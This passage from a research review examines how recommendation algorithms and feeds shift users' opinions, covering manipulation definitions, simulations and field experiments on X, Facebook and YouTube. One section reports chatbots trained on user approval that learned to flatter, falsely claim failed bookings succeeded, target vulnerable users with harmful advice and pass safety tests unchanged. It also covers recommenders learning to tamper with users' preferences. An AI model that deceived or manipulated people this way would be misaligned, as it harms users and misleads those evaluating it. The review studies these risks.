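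Posts that resemble print headlines are not necessarily milder, however. In another of Shen's regressions, each extra point of print slant was associated with 0.34 extra points of slant in the post before the announcement and 0.62 afterwards. The posts for the most slanted print stories became more slanted relative to other posts. The phrase-based score is also a crude measure of framing. One New York Times post about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored 7.17 points to the left, while the print headline about "Dismantling the Care Act" scored zero. Few readers would see much political difference between the two.

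Shen also estimates that Facebook's algorithm roughly tripled the reward for slant compared with readers' preferences alone, and that removing its weighting of ideology would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. Both figures come from a model that assumes newspapers benefit from added slant only through views and engagement. Editors may also write differently online because of their own politics or to please paying subscribers, so 90% may overstate the algorithm's share.

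## When a platform gains by changing what users think

The click-counting recommender of Rossi and colleagues changes the user's opinion as a side effect. But a recommender that maximises clicks over a whole month can learn that some opinions bring more clicks than others and that its recommendations can produce those opinions. An operator can also pick an opinion and push users toward it, as Perra and Rocha's platform did when it replaced a tenth of each timeline with posts favouring one side.

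The user may end up with the same opinion in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An operator can correct a side effect once it has measured it. A learned incentive lasts as long as the training objective rewards it. Deliberate steering needs outside scrutiny, since the operator has no reason to report it.

### Definitions of manipulation

The test for manipulation introduced earlier depends on why a recommender favours an item. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) break manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective. A system can have an incentive without intent, for instance when it has had too little data to learn that influencing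 people would raise its reward.

Whether manipulation must be covert is disputed. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that it requires some ignorance, because influence a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they reject it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since they work openly. Feeds are partly covert, because most users know that an algorithm picks their posts but few know what it is designed to maximise.

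Intent is a problem for lawyers too, because an algorithm may do things its designers never planned. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the aims of the designers or the product, or replacing it with a test of foreseeable harm, as in negligence law. Under the negligence standard, a company could not easily excuse itself by saying nobody meant to build an incentive into the system, because researchers have published work on such incentives for years.

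### Why a longer horizon rewards influence

In the single-user model, a recommender can gain clicks by planning. As described earlier, the recommender can get stuck on the −1 path, where the user's opinion is −0.30 and it gets 0.64 clicks per item instead of 0.77. Suppose it could calculate how the user's opinion responds, and switched to showing +1 items 95% of the time. The first item after the switch would have only a 37% chance of a click. By the fourth item, the opinion would have risen to about 0.29 and the click rate would be almost back to its old level. By the tenth, total clicks since the switch would have overtaken what the old policy would have earned.

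Switching therefore increases a recommender's total clicks over the next ten or more items, but not over the next nine. A recommender that switches to get these extra clicks is manipulating the user by the test above, because it gives up early clicks only for the items' effect on the user's opinion.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system then gains 100 points for each further one it shows him. If it gains nothing by leaving him alone, it breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third.

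They also prove a general result for simplified cases in which a person has two possible states of mind, nothing is random, and the change from one state to the other is irreversible. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon. A smaller advantage or a larger initial loss of reward only lengthens the horizon required.

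A system that optimises only the next click has no such plan, but it can still shift opinions, as the click-counting recommender does. Clickbait also shifts opinion, because it wins a click now but makes the user trust the feed less later. That loss of trust shows up only over a longer horizon. According to the 2024 paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Lengthening the horizon for this reason may also encourage slower kinds of influence.

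It can also be unclear whether a system is short-sighted. Engineers retrain and adjust their models and keep the versions that do best for the business. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that this process can favour long-term influence even if each model predicts only the next click. Engineers are more likely to keep a version that happens to make users easier to please, even though they don't choose it for that reason.

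### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023, first circulated in 2021) used a simulation to test whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a plan by itself. The paper defines an algorithm as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This definition avoids the question of intent because it compares only what the two algorithms do.

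Five simulated users, ranging from "strong left" to "strong right", receive 30 political articles apiece, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong left user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever partisan users receive an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. The recommender uses Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action brings. Its only inputs are its past recommendations and the clicks they received.

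The algorithm learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mainly showed partisan users articles from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them articles from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom opposing articles could not polarise. The algorithm followed the same three phases with partisan users who were not part of its training.

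The timing makes sense. If, for example, each opposing article raises the click rate for the user's own side by a tenth, then showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average and raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing article from 40% to 44%. The platform gains clicks overall only if at least eight left-wing articles follow. Seven opposing articles are enough to reach the ceiling, and more would bring no further gain.

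The strategy depends on the assumption that seeing opposing views makes people hold their own more strongly. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this assumption from research on social media users and describe their version as greatly simplified. Under the averaging rules in most of the models discussed so far, right-wing articles would pull the user to the right and reduce clicks on left-wing ones, so the tactic would backfire. The simulation is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find a profitable way to change users' opinions if there is one, but it doesn't show that this particular tactic would work on real users.

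Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of its recommendations and then stayed with the source that had the best record. They find it worrying that the algorithm kept converging on tampering even though this policy, which does not tamper, earned similar rewards. A more hopeful reading is that a platform might be able to give up tampering without losing much reward. However, the alternative still polarises partisan users by accident, because about three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side.

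### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A platform that wants to avoid changing its users needs to know how a new recommender would affect them before it goes live. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers users' preferences from their choices and simulates how those preferences would change under a different recommender.

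They tested the idea on simulated users because the estimates can be checked against true preferences only in simulation. Each user's preference is represented as a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130°. At each step, users choose from a list of items, and their preferences drift toward ones they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users' preferences into those regions.

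One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The researchers trained each with and without a penalty for departing from "safe shifts", preference changes they trusted not to be especially harmful. The two safe shifts were no change and the change that a random feed would cause, which they called the natural preference shift.

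The penalised recommenders maximised the sum of three scores. All three rate the items that users chose, the first by users' current preferences, the second by their initial preferences and the third by the preferences they would have had with a random feed:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
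| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users would have found its content worthless by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift and reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The gains in the other two columns are less surprising, since the penalty directly rewards those scores.

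These results assume perfect knowledge of users' preferences. For the unpenalised long-term recommender, the trained model estimated a score of 1.28 by users' initial preferences and 2.05 by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. The true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but an auditor relying on its estimates would have concluded that the content suited users' initial preferences fairly well. The errors were smaller for the penalised recommender, perhaps because it kept users closer to the behaviour in the records.

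The researchers designed the simulation to make influence profitable, so the experiment shows that the method can work under that condition. They acknowledge that real platforms may not have the same opportunity to profit and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

### No baseline is neutral

The random feed in this simulation also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. Random recommendations change the user's opinion in the click model too. A penalty for departing from this baseline therefore favors the changes that random recommendations cause, even though nobody asked for them.

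Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what should count as the absence of a recommender. It could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's algorithm or no platform at all, and each could lead to different opinions. If people would have become more polarised without the recommender, a penalty based on that baseline would count their polarisation as safe and discourage the platform from reducing it.

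The 2024 paper compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences and finds flaws in all of them. A system that serves people's initial preferences may keep them from changing their minds, while one that serves their final preferences has an incentive to change those preferences. Bob, for example, is delighted with his feed once he is a believer. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as being left alone, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

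The mathematics also cannot determine which changes are bad. The same numbers would apply to a platform drawing Bob toward conspiracy theories and to a good parent teaching a child to like vegetables.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, instead favour asking people what preferences they want to have. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender that helped the second person like mushrooms would be giving them what they want, but a penalty on every departure from the natural shift would discourage it from doing so.

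Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change the user and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform next month or, after a change, whether they approve of it.

Approval after the fact is weak protection, since Bob would give it. Consent in advance is better, but it requires the platform to predict how each item will change the user, and a platform that can do this also knows enough to steer the user. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might also change users' meta-preferences, although they expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Asking users still has a clear advantage over the other proposals, because users choose the standard themselves, but a platform might not respect an answer that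 costs it money.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot can be trained on thumbs-up ratings much as a recommendation algorithm can be trained on clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and training then made replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely.

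The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In conversations about politics, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged violence or drug use if the user wanted to hear that. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more of these users went ahead.

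On political questions, the chatbot gains by matching the user's opinion rather than changing it. In an averaging model, this leaves the opinion where it is, but under the reinforcing rule described earlier, agreement alone can make people more extreme. The chatbot's treatment of undecided users is closer to user tampering, because it earns approval by changing their decision. It did not need a long horizon to do this, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten steps did not make the behaviour noticeably worse, because the training was too unstable.

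Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by changing it so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. A chatbot that can tell users apart can exploit a few of them without losing approval from the rest. This targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

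Attempts to prevent the behaviour partly failed. Adding safety examples, which made up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the chatbot look better on tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter often missed.

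The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues are cautious about reading this as intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

No real users took part. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human approval led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. In a more recent experiment on everyday advice, led by a researcher named Shen, chatbots with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), by a different team also led by a researcher named Shen, adapts that design to test whether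 an interface that discloses manipulation can counteract the effect.

Training a chatbot on user approval can make it behave manipulatively toward simulated users, and chatbots with hidden aims can shift real people's beliefs. Researchers have not yet trained a chatbot on real users' approval while tracking what those users come to believe.

### Steering one person to move another

An operator who wants to spread an opinion can steer users directly, without waiting for an algorithm to learn an incentive to do so. Wu and colleagues studied how far this steering spreads when the platform misleads only one person. The platform always predicts the same value for that person and accurately predicts everyone else's last expressed opinion. All innate opinions are 0, so any change in opinion must come from the steering.

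The theorem covers networks in which everyone is connected to everyone else and has the same peer susceptibility, strictly between 0 and 1. If an untargeted person ignores the platform completely, their opinion moves further the more susceptible the other untargeted people are to the platform.

In a three-person example, Emil, Fay and Gus each have an innate opinion of 0 on the scale from 0 to 1 and a peer susceptibility of a = 0.5, and each listens equally to the other two. The platform always predicts 1 for Emil, whose platform susceptibility is b = 0.5, so he starts every conversation at 0.5. Gus ignores the platform.

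If Fay also ignores the predictions, Emil settles at 0.30 and the others at 0.10. Gus's value is half of his own 0 plus half of 0.20, the average of Emil's and Fay's opinions. Retraining doesn't change these values, because neither Fay nor Gus uses the predictions.

Now let Fay have b = 0.9. After the first conversation, the platform correctly predicts 0.10 for her, so she enters the second at 0.09 instead of 0 and leaves it at 0.154. The platform then predicts 0.154, which moves her up again, and Gus follows because he listens to her. He reaches 0.118 after the second conversation and eventually settles at about 0.14. The table gives the final opinions:

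| Fay's platform susceptibility | Emil | Fay | Gus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

An auditor who checked Fay's predictions would find no errors, because each one matches the opinion she last expressed. Together, though, they amplify the effect of the false prediction that the platform gives Emil.

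In this small group, the loop can increase the effect on Gus by at most half, but it can do more in a large population. Suppose everyone is connected, a = 0.5, and the platform steers a tenth of the people, each with b = 0.5, toward 1. By the same equations, someone who ignores the platform moves to 0.025 if all the untargeted people ignore it, and to about 0.095 if nearly all of them have b = 0.9.

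Wu and colleagues also steered a random tenth of the people in their Pokec simulation toward an opinion of 1. The opinion of a person who ignored the platform drifted further with each retraining and passed the level it would have reached if only the steered people had used the platform. This also happened with imperfect predictors. As with their consensus result, the effect is large only if people are very susceptible to the platform.

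### Measuring a platform's power

A regulator may want to know how much a platform could change people without having to prove what it intends. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this:

performative power = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over all people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is the data on person u under the platform's current policy, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the platform took action f instead. The data might be opinions, clicks or minutes watched. Whoever applies the measure must choose which people and actions to include and how to measure distance.

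In the three-person example with b = 0.9 for Fay, accurate predictions would leave everyone at 0. Steering Emil changes opinions by 0.23 on average. If the platform could also predict 1 for Fay, the average change would be 0.47. That would be the platform's performative power over the group, even if the platform had never used it.

A short experiment would underestimate the effect of steering Emil. After one conversation, the average change is only 0.17, because Fay's predictions have not yet changed. Wu and colleagues warn that standard methods for estimating causal effects may understate platforms' power for this reason.

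Hardt and colleagues also prove that a platform with little performative power can gain hardly anything by steering users instead of fitting its model to the data it already has. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and two firms with interchangeable services can end up with none. Social networks are rarely interchangeable, however, because users who leave one may lose touch with their friends.

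Outsiders can estimate a lower bound on this power without knowing how the algorithm works. Hardt and colleagues propose doing this by measuring how an item's position in the display order affects users. When two items have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference decides which one appears first, so comparing such cases can isolate the effect of position. The platform can change the order, so its power must be at least as large as that effect. For example, if moving videos of a certain genre up one place makes the average viewer watch them for four more minutes a day, the platform's power over that viewing time is at least four minutes a day.

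Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the same measure can help a regulator judge in advance whether a platform could cause a particular change, or estimate afterwards the effect of its conduct. To measure power over opinions, though, researchers have to change people's feeds and then ask them what they think, as they have done with X's feed, because four more minutes of viewing is not a change of opinion.

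## What experiments on real feeds have found

In randomized experiments, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people and then surveyed them. Removing a ranking algorithm hardly changed people's politics. Introducing one changed some opinions, and moving hostile posts up or down a feed changed how people felt about the other party. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, but the experiments tested only part of the feedback loop between algorithms and opinions.

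### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and a default feed that reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, paid them to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, and surveyed them again after about seven weeks.

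Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had it off and another that switched it off for people who had it on.

Switching on the recommendation algorithm shifted an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. By topic, the shift was 0.11 standard deviations for policy priorities, 0.08 for views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 0.12 for views on the war in Ukraine, where opinions moved toward the Kremlin's position.

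Switching the algorithm off moved the same index 0.02 to the right, a change well within what chance could produce. The sample was three times as large as in the other experiment, and the reported p-value implies that any leftward shift was smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on partisanship or hostility between the parties (affective polarisation).

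The group averages show the asymmetry most clearly:

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off | Stayed algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable (%) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Does not view President Zelensky positively (%) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 41.0 |
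| Follows a conservative account (%) | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 |

The three groups with any exposure to the algorithm ended up with similar results, and only the group that avoided it throughout differed. Seven weeks seem to have been enough to bring newcomers to roughly the level of long-standing users.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users follow. The algorithm shows users unfamiliar accounts, and users follow some of these and keep following them after the algorithm is turned off.

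A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts by political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. Participants who switched the algorithm on also followed a larger number of conservative activists, but not a larger number of liberal accounts. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological.

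That last figure is the best evidence for the explanation, but only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The effects of switching it on and switching it off were measured in different people, and those who began with the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. A third stage that removed the algorithm from half of the people who had newly received it would have tested the explanation directly.

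If the explanation is right, the single-user model of Rossi and colleagues has a weakness. In that model, an opinion drifts back toward its starting point once the recommendations stop. On X, part of the effect seems to persist because users keep following accounts that were recommended to them. Models of suggested contacts include such lasting ties, but real users form few of them. The X experiment raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by less than four percentage points.

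The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents. Democrats barely moved, although the conservative share of their political posts rose more, from 5.4% to 9.3%, compared with 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. The sample is too small for a firm comparison between the parties. But if one group moved right and the other stayed where it was, their average opinions moved further apart, which a survey of hostility would not measure.

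It is unclear why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests instead that the pattern may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to reward conservative content in that time and place. Posts in the algorithmic feed did have nearly five times as many likes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If Quattrociocchi's is correct, the same algorithm could push opinion leftward in another country.

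### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the best evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 American election, and it suggested the opposite. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), these users spent far less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

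In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but made it show users less from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. Among 23,377 users, the like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. This had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight.

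These null results are precise, so a lack of participants cannot explain them, but the treatment might have been too small. An average participant's daily views of like-minded posts fell from 143 to 92, while views of posts from the other side rose from about 55 to 71. But only about 7% of what a typical user sees on Facebook is political. If that share applied to all these posts, the treatment removed about four like-minded political posts a day and added about one from the other side.

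Other trials in the project also found little effect on polarisation. Removing all reshared posts changed what people saw but not their measured polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that hiding political adverts from 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates.

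Leaving a platform altogether may have a larger effect than switching to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation, and a 2020 experiment in which it reduced net support for Trump, though the second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. They point out that deactivation, unlike a chronological feed, also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

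All the Meta trials that changed the feed involved existing users, so they resemble the half of the X study that switched the algorithm off. When the results came out, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal documents in 2021, objected that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by the autumn of 2020, and that these groups would have flooded a chronological feed with problematic content (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Nyhan and colleagues also say that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. But they found no sign that the results differed by how long people had been on Facebook, which counts somewhat against the idea that years of exposure had hidden the effect.

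### The dispute over Meta's temporary changes

The algorithm changed during these experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, some of them to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. These changes altered the comparison feed in the experiment by Guess and colleagues, whose paper did not report them.

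Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If a reduction of that size had applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. But the drop began on 3 November, and the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. Counting the reduction only from 3 November raises the figure to roughly 32%. Both figures assume that the temporary changes caused the whole drop and that the two datasets are comparable, although they define untrustworthy content differently.

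The criticism therefore does more to weaken the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation than it does to weaken the null result on attitudes. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm set more cautiously than usual, and switching people away from a less cautious one might have changed their attitudes more.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The argument later widened to Meta's role in the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two members of the academic team, reject the charge that they gave Meta control over how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* answers that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and describes the break-glass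 measures as intentional.

Nyhan and colleagues report that the academics registered their analysis plan in advance, took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, and that Meta could not block publication. But an internal Facebook classifier estimated who was liberal or conservative, and registering a plan in advance cannot stop a company from changing the feed during a trial.

### Hostile posts and hostile feelings

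Another group of trials selected posts by content rather than by author. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people read it. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved posts that had at least four. *Science* published the study in 2025.

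The trial lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers changed participants' feeds on the last seven. Among 727 participants in the first of two parallel experiments, moving hostile posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 529 participants in the second, adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were reading, but not in the survey afterwards.

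The two effects are similar in size, although the first treatment changed exposure much more. Hostile posts made up about 17 of the 158 posts an average participant viewed each day. The first treatment removed about 15 of them, and the second added about four. Nyhan and colleagues had warned that increasing exposure to polarising content might do more harm than reducing it does good. These figures weakly support that, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

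*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The researchers assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 election. The rankings promoted content such as constructive comments, posts that appeal to both parties and reliable news. On average across the five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling less warmth toward their own party.

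Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similarly small amounts. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed. Two of the five rankings had a significant effect on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 standard deviations), and the other added news (0.044).

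These trials and the X study together suggest that opinions and hostility respond to different changes in the feed. Seven weeks of X's own algorithm shifted people's opinions on Trump and Ukraine but not their feelings about the other party, while a week with fewer hostile posts did change those feelings. A model that represents each person with a single number cannot reproduce both results.

### Slanted video recommendations

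*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website built to resemble YouTube. The experiments tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that each recommendation leads viewers to something more partisan than the last. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the first three experiments, which covered gun control and the minimum wage.

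Participants began with one video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube. In the slanted condition, most recommendations matched the political side of the video just watched, while in the balanced condition, half supported that side and half opposed it. Each choice shaped the next set of options, so the experiment had a small feedback loop.

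The slanted recommendation system changed what people watched and for how long, but had little effect on their views about the policy, their hostility toward the other party or their trust in the media. The average session lasted 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is long enough for the result to count against strong versions of the rabbit hole hypothesis, in which a few partisan videos in a row change people's minds. Liu and colleagues say that the design cannot address long exposure or small groups of especially susceptible people. The site also did not use one session to adjust recommendations in the next, so feedback could not build up across sessions.

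### Effects that the comparison cancels out

A randomised trial measures the difference between people who receive a treatment and people who do not. When recommendations and opinions influence each other, some of the platform's influence reaches both groups, so the measured difference does not include it.

One reason a trial can understate the effect of changing a ranking for everyone is that participants' contacts still influence them. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, suppose a new ranking moves the opinion that a person brings to conversations by 0.10, and everyone has a peer susceptibility of a = 0.5. If the platform changes the ranking for everybody, each person's final opinion moves by 0.10. If it changes the ranking for one person in a large network, their contacts' opinions stay the same, so that person's opinion moves by only (1 − a) × 0.10 = 0.05. At a = 0.9 it would move by 0.01,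 and the trial would miss nine tenths of the effect. Iyer lists a version of this problem among the limits of the chronological-feed trial, since participants kept seeing posts from friends whose feeds were still algorithmic.

Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for all users would reduce hostility more than their trial did, partly because less polarised people like and share posts that are less polarising. They also expect journalists and politicians to adapt to a new ranking, which they have no reason to do when it affects only a few thousand desktop users. Both expectations are reasonable, but the trial did not test either.

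The recommendation model is another route. A platform normally trains one model on everyone's data, so a few thousand participants hardly affect what it learns. If retraining has already pulled the whole population toward the same view, treated and untreated users have moved together and the measured difference is zero. The trial then shows the effect of partly removing one person from a feedback loop that continues around them. None of these trials assigned whole communities to separate models, each trained only on its own members, which would have brought both routes into the comparison.

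People can also switch to another platform's algorithm. Iyer reports that participants with a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, which both have recommendation algorithms. This substitution may partly explain the null result on polarisation.

### Slow change

If a feed eventually shifted an opinion by 0.5 standard deviations but took two years to produce half of that shift, the opinion would have moved by 0.02 standard deviations after seven weeks and 0.04 after three months. Effects of that size would be hard to detect in most of the trials described here, even though the eventual change would be large.

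The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* makes a similar point about the Meta experiments. It puts their effect on affective polarisation at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with nationwide growth of 1.1, and concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially. If platforms had caused a tenth of that growth at a steady pace over ten years, six weeks would account for about 0.001 standard deviations. The institute adds that there are other reasons to doubt a large contribution, so the experiments' inability to test for one should not count as evidence that it exists.

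There is some evidence against very slow change. On X, newcomers caught up with long-standing users within seven weeks. The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues also found an effect no larger than the ten-day trial by Piccardi and colleagues did, whereas a larger effect would be expected if effects kept building up. But the two trials tested different rankings, and Stray's team could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the final effect, because users typically adjust to a changed algorithm within about three months. That figure is for how people use a platform, and their attitudes could take longer to change.

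### What the results mean for the models

The link from opinions to clicks is well supported. When Facebook showed people fewer like-minded posts, they became more likely to engage with the ones they did see and less likely to engage with any given post from the other side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement led people to consume more extreme articles. These results support the direction of the click rule in the single-user model, but not its exact shape.

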